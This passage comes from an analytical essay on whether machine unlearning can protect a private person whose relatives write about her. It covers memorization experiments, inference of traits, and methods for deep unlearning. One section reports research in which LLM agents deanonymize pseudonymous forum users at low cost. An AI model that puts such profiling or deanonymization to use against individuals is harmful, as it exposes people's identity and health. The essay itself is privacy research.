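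Regulators could instead place the duty on whoever uses the model for a particular purpose. That would cover the insurer, whose files regulators can inspect, but probably not a landlord who asks a public chatbot about Mara before showing her a flat. A commentary in Tech Policy Press suggests regulating what models can infer, partly through compulsory impact assessments. Such a rule might forbid public chatbots from estimating the health of named private individuals. Developers would probably comply by training the model to refuse or by filtering its answers, so the rule would lead to a form of suppression, with the same limits. But unlike an exclusion list, the rule would not require Mara to apply for protection, or anyone to record her mother's illness in order to hide it.

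*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would regulate an earlier step. In its example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, handles a loan for a customer who has given only her name and address. The agent infers that she is a woman living in a small town. The paper argues that an agent acts unlawfully if it infers a protected attribute such as sex without being asked, because nobody told the customer that the agent would use her data for this purpose. No regulator has yet tested this position. It is also hard to apply to a language model, which may register that "Mara" is usually a woman's name just by processing a sentence. A rule about what the system writes, stores or passes on would be easier to enforce.

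### Who decides what is unreasonable

Wachter and Mittelstadt say that organisations should not be the only judges of whether an inference is worth the harm it may do. They also reject public expectations as the standard, since a practice can become normal without being justified. The decision would then fall to regulators, courts or some other outside reviewer, who would have to balance interests that people weigh very differently.

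*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how users react to language models' inferences about them, would leave much of the decision to users, who could choose whether the system keeps an inference, reuses it or shares it. The inferences that worried people in the study were often unhelpful to them too, for example because the system had treated something temporary as permanent, so giving users control need not make a chatbot less useful. But these controls would do little for someone other than the user, such as Mara when the landlord asks about her. The privacy association IAPP gives another example, in which a smart home assistant notices the account holder's spouse coming home late and starts recommending supplements for insomnia.

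Someone might object that nobody needs to decide, because a person who waives privacy over some information also waives it over whatever follows from it. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses this idea. Such a waiver might justify inferences from Mara's own blog, but it can't justify the inference about Huntington's disease, because Eva, not Mara, shared the information behind it.

A fairly practical answer is to set general rules for the clearest cases, such as health inferences about named insurance applicants, and review the rest case by case. The German rule on addresses worked this way, without requiring a lender or a customer to settle what "reasonable" means in general.

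### Relatives who want to speak

Rules about inferences interfere less with relatives than deleting third-party mentions would, because Jonas and Eva can keep their posts up. But such rules could still prevent relatives from using a model to discuss their own lives. Jonas has the same parents as Mara, and therefore the same initial risk of Huntington's disease. If he tells a chatbot about Eva's illness and asks about his own risk, the correct answer also applies to Mara. A strict ban on inferring one person's health from another's would stop the chatbot from answering him.

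Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right they propose would have to be balanced against freedom of expression. The right would also place duties on organisations that analyse people, not on people who talk about their families. The same inference could then be lawful when Jonas asks for it and unlawful when an insurer uses it. That distinction is workable for an insurer but much harder to apply to a public chatbot, which can't reliably tell Jonas from a stranger who claims to be him. The developer would have to choose between sometimes refusing to help Jonas and sometimes telling strangers about Mara.

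### Whether to give up deletion

Deletion is one of the few tools that individuals control. Mara can request it without showing that anyone has harmed her or persuading a public body to take her side. But she can contest an inference only if she finds out about it, and an insurer might raise her premium without telling her why. Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirement to explain inferences in advance would help only if the insurer complied.

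Supporters of the fourth view can reply that regulating inferences does not require abolishing deletion. Barocas and Nissenbaum keep a role for consent, and the right to contest an inference would belong to individuals. For generative AI, *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) treats unlearning as a partial remedy, alongside collecting less data, limiting its uses and strengthening oversight, and calls for a remedy proportionate to the harm. Solove (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, argues that privacy law now falls far short on AI but could do much more if lawmakers rethought it.

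This combined version is more convincing than a choice between the two. Deletion protects Mara even from organisations that would break a rule about use, because nobody can misuse data that no longer exist. Even in the example with a correlation of 0.8, withholding her own score leaves 36% of its variance unexplained, and deletion may protect much more when the information is something only she has written down. But a rule about insurance can stop an insurer from using Eva's post, which deletion can't do. Neither would do much about a curious neighbour with a chatbot, who makes no formal decision about Mara and may never have read her blog.

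## What a model can say about a person it was not trained on

The curious neighbour can ask about Mara without giving a reason, so her exposure depends on what the chatbot can answer. Suppose the developer has retrained the model without her blog. On the own-data view, the model has forgotten her, whatever it still outputs about her. Supporters of the second view expect it to output a great deal. Researchers have begun to measure how much information remains by training language models from scratch with chosen text left out.

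### Retraining without memorized passages

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. They took the opening 50-token passage of every document, gave each model the first half, and checked whether it produced the second half exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest completed 175,813. Liu and colleagues then deleted those passages from the training data, trained new models from scratch, and repeated the test.

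To delete a passage, a developer needs a rule for what counts as the same passage. The weakest rule in the experiment removed only exact copies of all 50 tokens. Stronger rules removed any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a memorized passage. These are the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Text deleted | Share of training data kept | Passages the retrained model still completed |
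|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (50 tokens) | 99.95% | 40.07% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.38% | 7.96% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.38% | 2.59% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.05% | 1.09% |

The other sizes gave similar results. The retrained models completed 40% to 48% of the passages after exact copies were deleted, and 1% to 1.8% after the strictest deletion. Liu and colleagues report much the same for 100-token passages, but their percentages for that test are identical to those in the table above, which looks like a copying error.

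Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-copies of all of them. One survivor was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with slightly different punctuation. Many survivors of the weakest rule were templates, such as a genealogy site's standard paragraph with a different surname each time. Most survivors of the strictest rule were patterns that a model can continue without having seen the passage, such as the ten times table or the letters of the alphabet. They found no passage that a model had recreated by more sophisticated means.

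Both sides can use this experiment. It supports the second view because the model still generated 40% of the passages after the developer had removed every exact copy, since other people's slightly different copies remained. More than nine tenths of those passages disappeared once the developer also deleted text that shared ten tokens in a row with them. If Jonas had pasted Mara's advice on pruning pear trees into a post and changed a few words, a search for exact copies would have missed it. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that unlearning may not stop a model from generating a passage, since even retraining, the standard that unlearning methods try to match, does not always do so.

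Supporters of the own-data view can point to the lower rows. Thorough deletion removed 1.6% of the training data and stopped the models from completing about 97% of the passages. Deleting one blog would remove far less data, because Liu and colleagues were removing 151,598 passages at once. The memorized passages were mostly text that many websites had copied. If nobody has copied Mara's blog, deleting the original may be enough.

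Other people might also quote Mara's blog a sentence at a time. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can assemble a text from fragments. They further trained existing models on damaged copies of texts that were too recent for the models to have seen. When the copies contained only short chunks surrounded by random tokens, the models mostly failed to reconstruct the text. When the researchers instead scattered random tokens through the whole text, even a half-billion-parameter model could reproduce it from copies with about half the tokens wrong. Scattered quotations of Mara's blog are more like the short chunks, so a model probably could not reconstruct the blog from them.

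But the experiment concerns exact wording. When Jonas writes that his sister Mara has moved to Gothenburg, his sentence may not share even five consecutive tokens with anything on her blog. A developer could delete every copy and near-copy of what Mara wrote and still leave his sentence in place.

### Questions about authors missing from the training data

Kim and colleagues tested their filter on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a researcher can be sure that a model has learned about them only from the benchmark. Kim and colleagues' comparison model learned the answers for 180 authors and never saw the 400 answers about the other 20. It corresponds to the named-data baseline, since no text about those 20 remained in its training data.

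This model still revealed the answers to nearly a quarter of the direct questions, and an example from Kim and colleagues helps explain why. One question asks what inspiration the author Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The benchmark's answer is that the city's rich culture, history and bustling life inspired him. The comparison model, which had never encountered Mammadov, answered that Baku's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere often appear in his works. The question had named the city, and the rest of the answer would suit almost any novelist from an old capital. Similar patterns in the other authors' profiles may also have helped.

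Kim and colleagues did not test a model that had learned about none of the authors, so it is unclear how much came from those patterns and how much from general knowledge of places like Baku. They also counted this answer as a leak, although a reader could easily have guessed it from the question.

The result makes tests of forgetting harder to interpret. The fully trained model answered 98.25% of direct questions correctly, but the training data for those 20 authors accounts for only about 74.5 percentage points of that, because the comparison model scored about 24% without it. An unlearning method that lowered the score to 24% would have matched retraining, though the model would still answer almost one question in four correctly.

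### Mickey Mouse and one person's health

Invented authors have no one, such as a brother, who writes about them, so CommonCanvas is closer to Mara's situation in this respect. This image generator learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs, which are third-party mentions if Disney's pictures count as Mickey's "own data".

Bogen and colleagues print one of the generated pictures and say it could count as substantially similar to Disney's character, the test in US copyright law. They don't report how often the model produces such pictures. Mickey Mouse is also a favourable case for the second view, since huge numbers of people photograph him, while Mara may appear in only a handful of Jonas's pictures. A developer who wanted to stop the model from drawing Mickey would have to decide how much else to remove, which Bogen and colleagues point out might include other cartoon mice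 and rodents.

In their example, a model reveals someone's health after learning from data about similar people, without any third-party mentions of that person. The example is a thought experiment, so it has no measured accuracy. How much the model reveals depends on how closely health correlates with the details the user supplies, such as an address. Suppose that 30% of people over 70 in a former mining town have a lung disease, compared with 6% of people that age elsewhere. A user could learn from a model trained on this data that a 75-year-old resident is five times as likely to have the disease as someone that age elsewhere. An answer that every such resident has the disease would be wrong about 70% of them.

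For the 30%, though, the answer would be correct about their health, even if none of them had supplied any data. Retraining without one resident's records would hardly change the 30% figure. So Dwork and Naor's point that a useful source of information can reveal something about a person who is not in it also applies to language models.

Bogen and colleagues also describe a model that generates a phone number after the developer has removed every text containing it, because the model has learned the format from other numbers. But a string of digits does little harm until someone connects it with a person. If seven digits of Mara's number are effectively random, a model that only imitates phone numbers has one chance in ten million of giving hers when a user asks for it.

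### Memory, inference and luck

Suppose a neighbour asks the retrained model where Mara lives, and it answers "Gothenburg". The model may have learned this from Jonas's posts, in which case it has a memory of her. It may have inferred the city from an email the neighbour pasted in, where Mara mentions walking past the Poseidon statue, a Gothenburg landmark. Or it may have guessed one of Sweden's largest cities only because her name sounds Swedish.

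These sources call for different remedies. Removing text about Mara from the training data can affect only answers from memory, because only those depend on what the data contain about her. If the answer comes from the email, a developer would have to suppress the answer or regulators would have to restrict its use. A lucky guess reveals nothing specific to Mara, although the neighbour may not be able to tell it was a guess.

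Luck can account for much of an impressive score. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a study of profiling people from the advertisements they see, 554 of the 891 participants were men. Someone who guessed "male" every time would be right 62% of the time without looking at any advertisements. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining errors that a method avoids:

gain = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

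The base rate is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In that group, a method with 65% accuracy on gender would have a gain of only 0.07. The same accuracy on age would be much more informative, with a gain of 0.56, because the largest age group, 25 to 34, made up only 21% of participants.

Staufer devised a test that separates memory from base rates. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measures how unexpected a model finds a sentence such as "Mara Lind lives in Gothenburg". The measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is lower for sentences that the model considers more probable. The test then asks how much of that probability is due to the person's name:

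score(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − *α* × average of [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*′, *v*)]

Here *h* is the person, *v* is a possible answer, and *h*₀ is a generic subject such as "This person". The first bracket measures how much more probable the answer becomes when the sentence names Mara. The second part subtracts the average effect of naming people with similar names, *h*′, weighted by *α*.

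The following numbers are made up, with *α* equal to 1. They leave out the part of the NLL that comes from the name itself, since that part is the same for every city.

| City | NLL for "This person" | NLL for Mara Lind | Average NLL for similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.5 − 1.7 = −0.2 |
| Gothenburg | 8.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 |

If asked directly, this model would favour Stockholm, because Stockholm has the lower NLL when the prompt names Mara. But any Swedish-sounding name makes Stockholm more probable. Gothenburg gets the higher score because Mara's name in particular makes it more probable, which suggests that the model has learned something about her. Staufer counts a fact as learned if the true answer scores higher than every false answer in a set.

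Staufer applied the test to 200 people and 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. Models held more facts about people with a larger presence on the web, and larger models held more than smaller ones. That is mildly reassuring for Mara, whose web presence is only her blog and her brother's posts. But Staufer took the facts from Wikidata, a public database that over-represents well-known people, so the results may not extend to people like her. The test also can't show whose text a model learned a fact from. A high score for Gothenburg could come from Mara's blog or from Jonas's posts.

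### Clues in the question

A prompt can also contain most of the answer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in tests that try to extract email addresses and phone numbers. The study covers 32 languages and uses models whose training data are public, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers gave a model the 100 tokens before an address or number in its training data and checked whether it produced that address or number.

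They measured how much of the answer the prompt had already given away:

overlap = length of the longest stretch shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

If Mara's phone number is 031-390 06 12 and the prompt contains her fax number, 031-390 06 13, the two share their first nine digits out of ten, so the overlap is 0.9. (Luo and colleagues adapt the measure slightly for each type of data.)

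The largest model recovered 527 email addresses, or 1.08% of those tested, and 118 phone numbers, or 0.23%. Overlap averaged 0.90 for the recovered addresses and 0.50 for the rest, and 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the recovered phone numbers had followed a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two.

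In another test, models were given a person's name and asked for that person's email address. They sometimes got it right by following common patterns, such as first name, dot, surname. This worked whether or not the address had been in the training data, which is good evidence that the models were not relying on memory.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how much personal information models memorize. They are probably right about the models they tested, but their method can underestimate memorization. It excludes cases where the prompt reveals most of Mara's number, even though the model may also have memorized it. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones memorize more. Phone numbers also differ from other facts because a model has to learn every digit exactly, while Jonas can mention Gothenburg in a dozen different sentences that all support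 the same answer.

### Inferring traits from someone's writing

Most studies of attribute inference on language models start with text the person wrote. A researcher gives a model someone's posts and asks about the writer's age, job or home town. The best-known early result comes from *Beyond Memorization*, which Staab and co-authors first posted in 2023. According to Staufer, they found that large models could predict traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. The models used clues that a skilled human investigator would also notice, but did the work much more cheaply.

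Later systems have scored higher. AutoProfiler, which Du and co-authors described in 2025, uses four cooperating AI agents to extract sensitive attributes from people's pseudonymous activity. Its reported accuracy is 85% to 92%. How much this improves on guessing depends on the attribute, since 85% is much harder to reach for a home town than for gender.

*IP-Dialog* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, were better than human annotators at inferring users' attributes from conversations. But the conversations were synthetic, and text generated to reflect a particular attribute may contain clearer clues than people leave by accident. *Beyond PII* (2025) points to a lack of real-world datasets for this kind of research, so it is hard to say how much the synthetic data affected the result.

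Models have done less well in tests on real conversations, at least when assessing personality. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used interviews with people who had also completed a standard personality questionnaire. The models' assessments were highly consistent with one another but matched the questionnaire results poorly. An employer who ran such an assessment twice and got similar results might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

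None of these tests depends on the model remembering the writer. If the neighbour pastes in Mara's email about the Poseidon statue, a model retrained without her blog, Jonas's posts and Eva's post could still use the statue's location to work out that she lives in Gothenburg. Removing names from the email would not help much either. *Beyond PII* reports that tools that clean up a message before the user sends it work for explicit details such as names, but are not very effective when a landmark gives away the city.

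### Linking anonymous accounts

So far, Eva's post has been traceable to her. If she had written it under a pseudonym, anyone using it to learn about Mara's health would first have to work out who wrote it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can identify people who write under pseudonyms.

The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. In one experiment, they found people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed the links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. They also split individual Reddit users' activity in two, by community or by date, and had the system try to match the halves. For comparison, they adapted a well-known method that other researchers had used to identify people from anonymous Netflix ratings.

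The table gives recall at 99% precision. Recall is the share of people with a match whom the system correctly identifies, and 99% precision means that one in a hundred of the system's matches is wrong.

| Task | Size of the test | Earlier method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 profiles, about 89,000 accounts | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match Reddit users across film communities | 9,781 users | 0% | 2.8% |
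| Match Reddit users' earlier and later comments, at least a year apart | 5,000 users, 10,000 candidates | Close to 0% | About a third |

The film result is low because the system received only people's opinions of films, and about half the users had discussed just one film in both halves. At 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of those users and 48.1% of users who had discussed ten or more films in both halves. A single post by Eva would therefore be much harder to link to her than an account she had used for years.

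Lermen and colleagues also let AI agents search the web. From edited summaries of 338 Hacker News users' activity, the agents correctly named 226 people, wrongly named 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers then tested the agents on interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agents appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so they can't be certain of them.

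These figures probably overstate the risk to someone who is trying to stay anonymous. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile may be less careful about what they reveal, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that someone has deliberately kept separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that a well-calibrated system should not make more false matches on ordinary accounts, even if it finds fewer true ones.

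That reply is less reassuring when most accounts have no match to find. Let *π* be the share of people who do have a match among the candidates. Let *r* be the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, *w* the share of them it matches wrongly, and *f* the share of everyone else for whom it claims a match. Then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose *r* is 50%, *w* is 0.5% and *f* is 1%. If everyone has a match, as everyone did in the experiments in the table, precision is 99%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 33%, so two thirds of the names the system gives are wrong.

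Lermen and colleagues examined this problem using Reddit accounts without a match. They estimate that a strict enough system would still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. But that would require *f* to be about one in a million, and they had only about 5,000 accounts without a match to measure it with. The estimate must therefore rest on the system having made no false matches among those accounts, since a single one would have put precision at about 4%. It is safer to conclude that the system works well when an attacker already has good reason to think the person is among the candidates, as Mara's neighbour might if Eva had mentioned using the forum.

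Memory may have contributed to these results, because the models had probably trained on Reddit and Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues found that the systems did better when the models put more effort into reasoning, which they take as some evidence that memory can't be the whole explanation. In the film test, more effort raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. This evidence is weak, because more reasoning could also help a model use what it remembers.

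For someone in Eva's position, it may not matter much whether a model was trained on her post. The attacker supplies the texts or finds them on the web, so a model that had never trained on the post could still compare it with her other writing. Taking the post down would protect her better than having a developer retrain the model without it, at least from attackers who have not already saved a copy.

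### Removing one person and keeping their contacts

None of these experiments removed a real person's own text from a language model's training data while keeping what relatives and friends had written. Liu and colleagues removed passages regardless of who they were about. The TOFU comparison left out everything about its invented authors, and Lermen and colleagues did no retraining. The social-network studies set aside people's own data and kept their contacts' data, but they tested statistical estimates and prediction methods simpler than language models.

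An experiment on Mara's question could use the three baselines. Let *a*(*X*) be the share of questions about a group of people that a model answers correctly after training on dataset *X*. As before, *D* is all the data, *O* is the people's own data and *T* is third-party mentions.

Loss from removing own data = *a*(*D*) − *a*(*D* without *O*)

Further loss from removing mentions = *a*(*D* without *O*) − *a*(*D* without *O* and *T*)

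If the first loss is large and the second is small, deleting the person's own data achieves most of what is possible, which would favour the own-data view. The reverse would favour the second view. Whatever the model still gets right after both removals must come from correlated data, the wording of the questions or luck. For TOFU's invented authors, the two losses add up to 74.5 points, but the benchmark can't separate them because it has no third-party mentions.

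A small first loss could be due to overlap between the sources. If Mara's blog and Jonas's posts both mention Gothenburg, removing either one may make no difference, even though each would have been enough by itself. To measure the overlap, the researchers would also need to remove the mentions while keeping the blog. The result could help Mara decide whether she and Jonas should ask for deletion together.

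Training the models need not be prohibitively expensive. Liu and colleagues' model with 1.6 billion parameters took the equivalent of eight days to train on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Researchers could recruit willing families, include their posts in the training data, and train one small model for each baseline. The harder problem is that a small model may fail to learn a fact that only Jonas mentions, so if it did not output where Mara lives, that would be poor evidence that a commercial chatbot wouldn't either.

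## Whether unlearning can remove the indirect routes to a fact

Researchers can afford to retrain a small model for an experiment, but a developer is unlikely to retrain a commercial model each time someone like Mara asks to be erased. Most unlearning methods instead train the finished model a little further, using text that shows it what to forget. These methods can often stop a model from stating a fact when asked directly, but they are much worse at removing the other facts from which a user could work it out.

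### Training a model to forget

Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the model gives to a sentence *s*, such as "Jonas Lind is Mara Lind's brother". Ordinary training makes a sentence more probable by lowering its loss, −log *p*(*s*). *Gradient ascent* does the reverse, adjusting the parameters so that the loss on the forget set goes up. In other words, it minimises

forget loss = average of log *p*(*s*) over the forget set

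The log-probability of a sentence has no lower limit, so training to reduce it has no natural end. Reducing the probability from one in a million to one in a billion counts as much as reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million, even though the sentence was already very unlikely. Each further step can damage other knowledge that depends on the same parameters.

*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, slows down as the model forgets. It minimises

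forget loss = (2/*β*) × average of log(1 + *r*ᵝ) over the forget set

Here *r* is the sentence's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and *β* (beta) is a setting, often 0.1. At the start, *r* is 1, and NPO pushes the probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. After that, it pushes 2*r*ᵝ/(1 + *r*ᵝ) times as hard as gradient ascent. With *β* at 0.1, the push falls to 67% of its original strength when the sentence is a thousandth as probable as it was in the original model, and to 18% when it is a ten-billionth as probable.

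Neither formula takes account of what the model should keep. Developers can add a retain term:

total loss = forget loss + *λ* × average of −log *p*(*s*) over the retain set

A higher *λ* (lambda) gives more weight to the retained text. The retain set might contain facts about other music teachers, so the model doesn't forget them along with Mara. Another version of the retain term penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set.

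One alternative trains the model to answer "I don't know". Another trains a copy of the model until it overlearns the forget set, then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. A third, RMU, changes the model's internal activity on the forget set, not only its final output.

### How a deleted fact comes back

Suppose Mara asks the developer to make the model forget that Jonas is her brother, because his posts reveal so much about her. After NPO, the model no longer names him as her brother, but it still identifies Eva as their mother and Per as their father. A user can therefore infer that Jonas is Mara's brother by asking who Eva's children are.

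Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, introduced the goal of *deep unlearning*, which means unlearning a fact so that nobody can deduce it from other facts the model keeps. Let *K* be the facts the model knew, *U* the facts it has lost, and *R* a set of rules, such as "two people with the same mother are siblings". The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if

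*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

Ω (omega) stands for the remaining facts together with everything that follows from them by the rules, however many steps it takes.

Deep unlearning aims to make a fact impossible to infer through any deduction that a given set of rules allows. This can require more than retraining equivalence, since a model retrained without Mara's blog could still learn from Jonas's posts who their parents are.

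Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules about families. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts. They tried to make the models unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time, using gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods.

For each fact, the researchers looked for sets containing only the deletions needed to block every way of deducing it. Their *recall* score is the share of such a set that the model lost, using the set with the highest share. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

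No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on a version of Llama 2 had the highest accuracy, averaging 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8, so deeply unlearning one fact removed an average of 23% of the others. Unlearning only the target fact did little harm, but deeply unlearning it could require deleting more than ten facts. Family relationships were affected most. At the same recall, gradient ascent on the two Llama models preserved over 80% of biographical facts but only about 60% of family facts.

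Recall also overstates the protection. In Mara's family, a sufficient set contains three facts: the target, one link through Eva and one link through Per. If the model forgets the target and the fact that Per is Mara's father, recall is 2/3, but a user can still deduce the target through Eva as easily as before.

A model does not necessarily deduce a fact from others it has learned. *Behemoth* (2026) trained models on artificial facts with the same structure as "Mary works at Acme Corp", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". A model that derived the third fact from the other two would need almost no extra capacity to hold it. But models could accurately learn a third fewer people when the implied facts were added, which suggests that they stored many of those facts separately. Deleting an implied fact may therefore keep it from a user who relies on the model to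 deduce it, but a user could still ask for the other two facts and combine them.

### Routes that are only probable

Real families don't always follow fixed rules. Under one of Wu and colleagues' rules, a woman is the mother of any child her husband fathered, which is wrong for stepmothers. Evidence can also suggest a fact without proving it. For example, someone who attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions may well be its chief executive.

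Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, designed a test for such cases with real facts from a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models with seven or eight billion parameters, they chose 200 facts that the model knew. They then collected other facts that linked the same two people or things in up to three steps, along with the model's confidence in each. OpenAI's o4-mini read these supporting facts and rated from 0 to 5 how surely it could infer the target. The score is

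effectiveness = (rating before − rating after) / rating before

If the rating falls from 5 to 3, effectiveness is 0.4. In most cases, the score was at least 20% lower than when Wei and colleagues tested only the target fact, and in more than half of them it was over 30% lower.

In one example, a model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. It still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, and that company with ownership of Brookfield Place. o4-mini could infer the forgotten fact from these two associations. The inference is only a good guess, since a company can own buildings by many architects, but a good guess may be enough for a landlord or an insurer.

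Some results were encouraging. NPO on the Llama model reached an effectiveness of 0.585 in one setting and left 94% of the model's answers about nearby, unrelated facts unchanged. Another method reached 0.941 on the Qwen model but changed 39% of that model's answers about such facts. *GONE* (2026) sets a similar challenge with facts from Wikidata. It tests whether a removed fact still leaks through chains of other facts and whether unrelated facts within three links survive.

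### Cutting the cheapest set of facts

Tests like these show which routes remain. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to remove these routes before the user finds them. Their method, DUMIC, chooses which facts to give to existing unlearning algorithms such as NPO.

To unlearn that Jonas is Mara's brother, one unlearning method would first search for indirect routes between them. It prompts the model for facts about Mara and notes every person or thing in the answer. It also examines the model's internal activity for related names that the answer left out. It then prompts the model for how Mara is connected to each one, and continues the search from each until it reaches Jonas or the route becomes too long.

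Next, a language model judges whether the facts along each route together support the target fact, since a route can connect two people without revealing that fact. For example, if Mara and Jonas had both lived in Gothenburg, that would link them without suggesting that they are siblings. The original model also answers a multiple-choice question about each fact along a route, which shows whether it knows the fact and how confident it is.

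Finally, DUMIC chooses which facts to delete. It treats the model's confidence in a fact as the cost of deleting it, and looks for the cheapest set that interrupts every route. Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that Eva is Mara's mother and 0.6 confident that she is Jonas's. For Per, the figures are 0.5 for Mara and 0.8 for Jonas. Breaking both routes takes one deletion from each, which gives four options:

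| Link through Eva to delete | Link through Per to delete | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eva and Mara | Per and Mara | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
| Eva and Mara | Per and Jonas | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| Eva and Jonas | Per and Mara | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Eva and Jonas | Per and Jonas | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 1.1. The developer would unlearn the two facts in this cut along with the target. A large network has too many combinations to list, but standard algorithms can find a minimum cut efficiently.

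### Deleting facts about people who asked for nothing

One of the deleted facts is that Eva is Jonas's mother. The fact does not mention Mara, and neither Eva nor Jonas asked for it to be deleted. If Jonas later asks the chatbot to help him write about his family, it may be unable to say who his mother is.

This cut also leaves the link that matters most to Mara's privacy. The model's confidence that Eva is her mother remains 0.9, because deleting that fact would have lost more information, so a user can still connect Mara with Huntington's disease. The developer could also target Mara's risk of the disease for removal. The model can infer that risk from two facts, that Eva is Mara's mother and that Eva has the disease. If the model learned of Eva's illness only from her forum post, its confidence in that fact might be 0.4, and deleting it would then lose the least information.

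That problem would recur, because models tend to be less confident of facts that few texts mention. A method that favors deleting low-confidence facts would therefore tend to remove facts about private people before facts about celebrities. This makes sense for preserving a model's general usefulness, but it is a poor way to divide the burden between Mara and her mother.

A developer could add an extra penalty for deleting any fact that does not mention the person who made the request. In the example, deleting Mara's links to both parents would have the lowest total penalty if the extra penalty were above 0.3. This option is always available because every route from Mara begins with a fact about her. However, it would remove more high-confidence knowledge from the model, and "Eva is Mara's mother" is also a fact about Eva. Wang and colleagues did not test such a penalty.

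### Results on Harry Potter

Wang and colleagues tested their method on characters from the Harry Potter novels, which many models know well. From the seven books, they extracted a network of 1,862 people, places and other things with 4,122 relationships between them. For each of two models, they chose as targets the 100 facts with the most supporting routes. One target might be that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents.

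They measured a route's confidence by its weakest link. A route scores 1 if the model now gets any fact along it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportion by which its confidence has fallen. Effectiveness is the average over each target's routes and then over all targets. These are the results for Google's Gemma 4, in a version with 31 billion parameters, using NPO with a retain term:

| What the model had to unlearn | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
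|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0.814 |
| 100 target facts | 0.387 | 92.6% | 0.778 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% | 0.662 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 0.744 |

Deleting every supporting fact closed nearly all the routes but ruined the model's knowledge of the surrounding story. Without the retain term, it reduced the reasoning score to zero. The cut avoided most of this damage but closed far fewer routes. It also added 132 facts to the forget set, so the developer would delete 132 extra facts for every 100 that someone might ask to delete.

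Effectiveness is an average, so a score of 0.583 does not mean that 58% of the targets are safe. Suppose the model's confidence that Eva is Jonas's mother falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the model gets Per's relationship to Mara wrong. The two routes score 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.75, but a user may still learn that Mara and Jonas are siblings from the model's answers about Eva's children.

The method did better on Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. With the same form of NPO, the cut raised effectiveness from 0.555 to 0.883, and 89% of nearby answers stayed the same. About half of this improvement came from choosing supporting facts and the rest from more training, since effectiveness was 0.716 when Wang and colleagues gave the model the same number of training examples, all about the targets.

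They also tried a form of training that takes less computation, adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. When they unlearned only the targets this way, three of the five algorithms had negative scores because the model's confidence in the supporting facts increased. The cut improved all three scores, but one remained slightly below zero.

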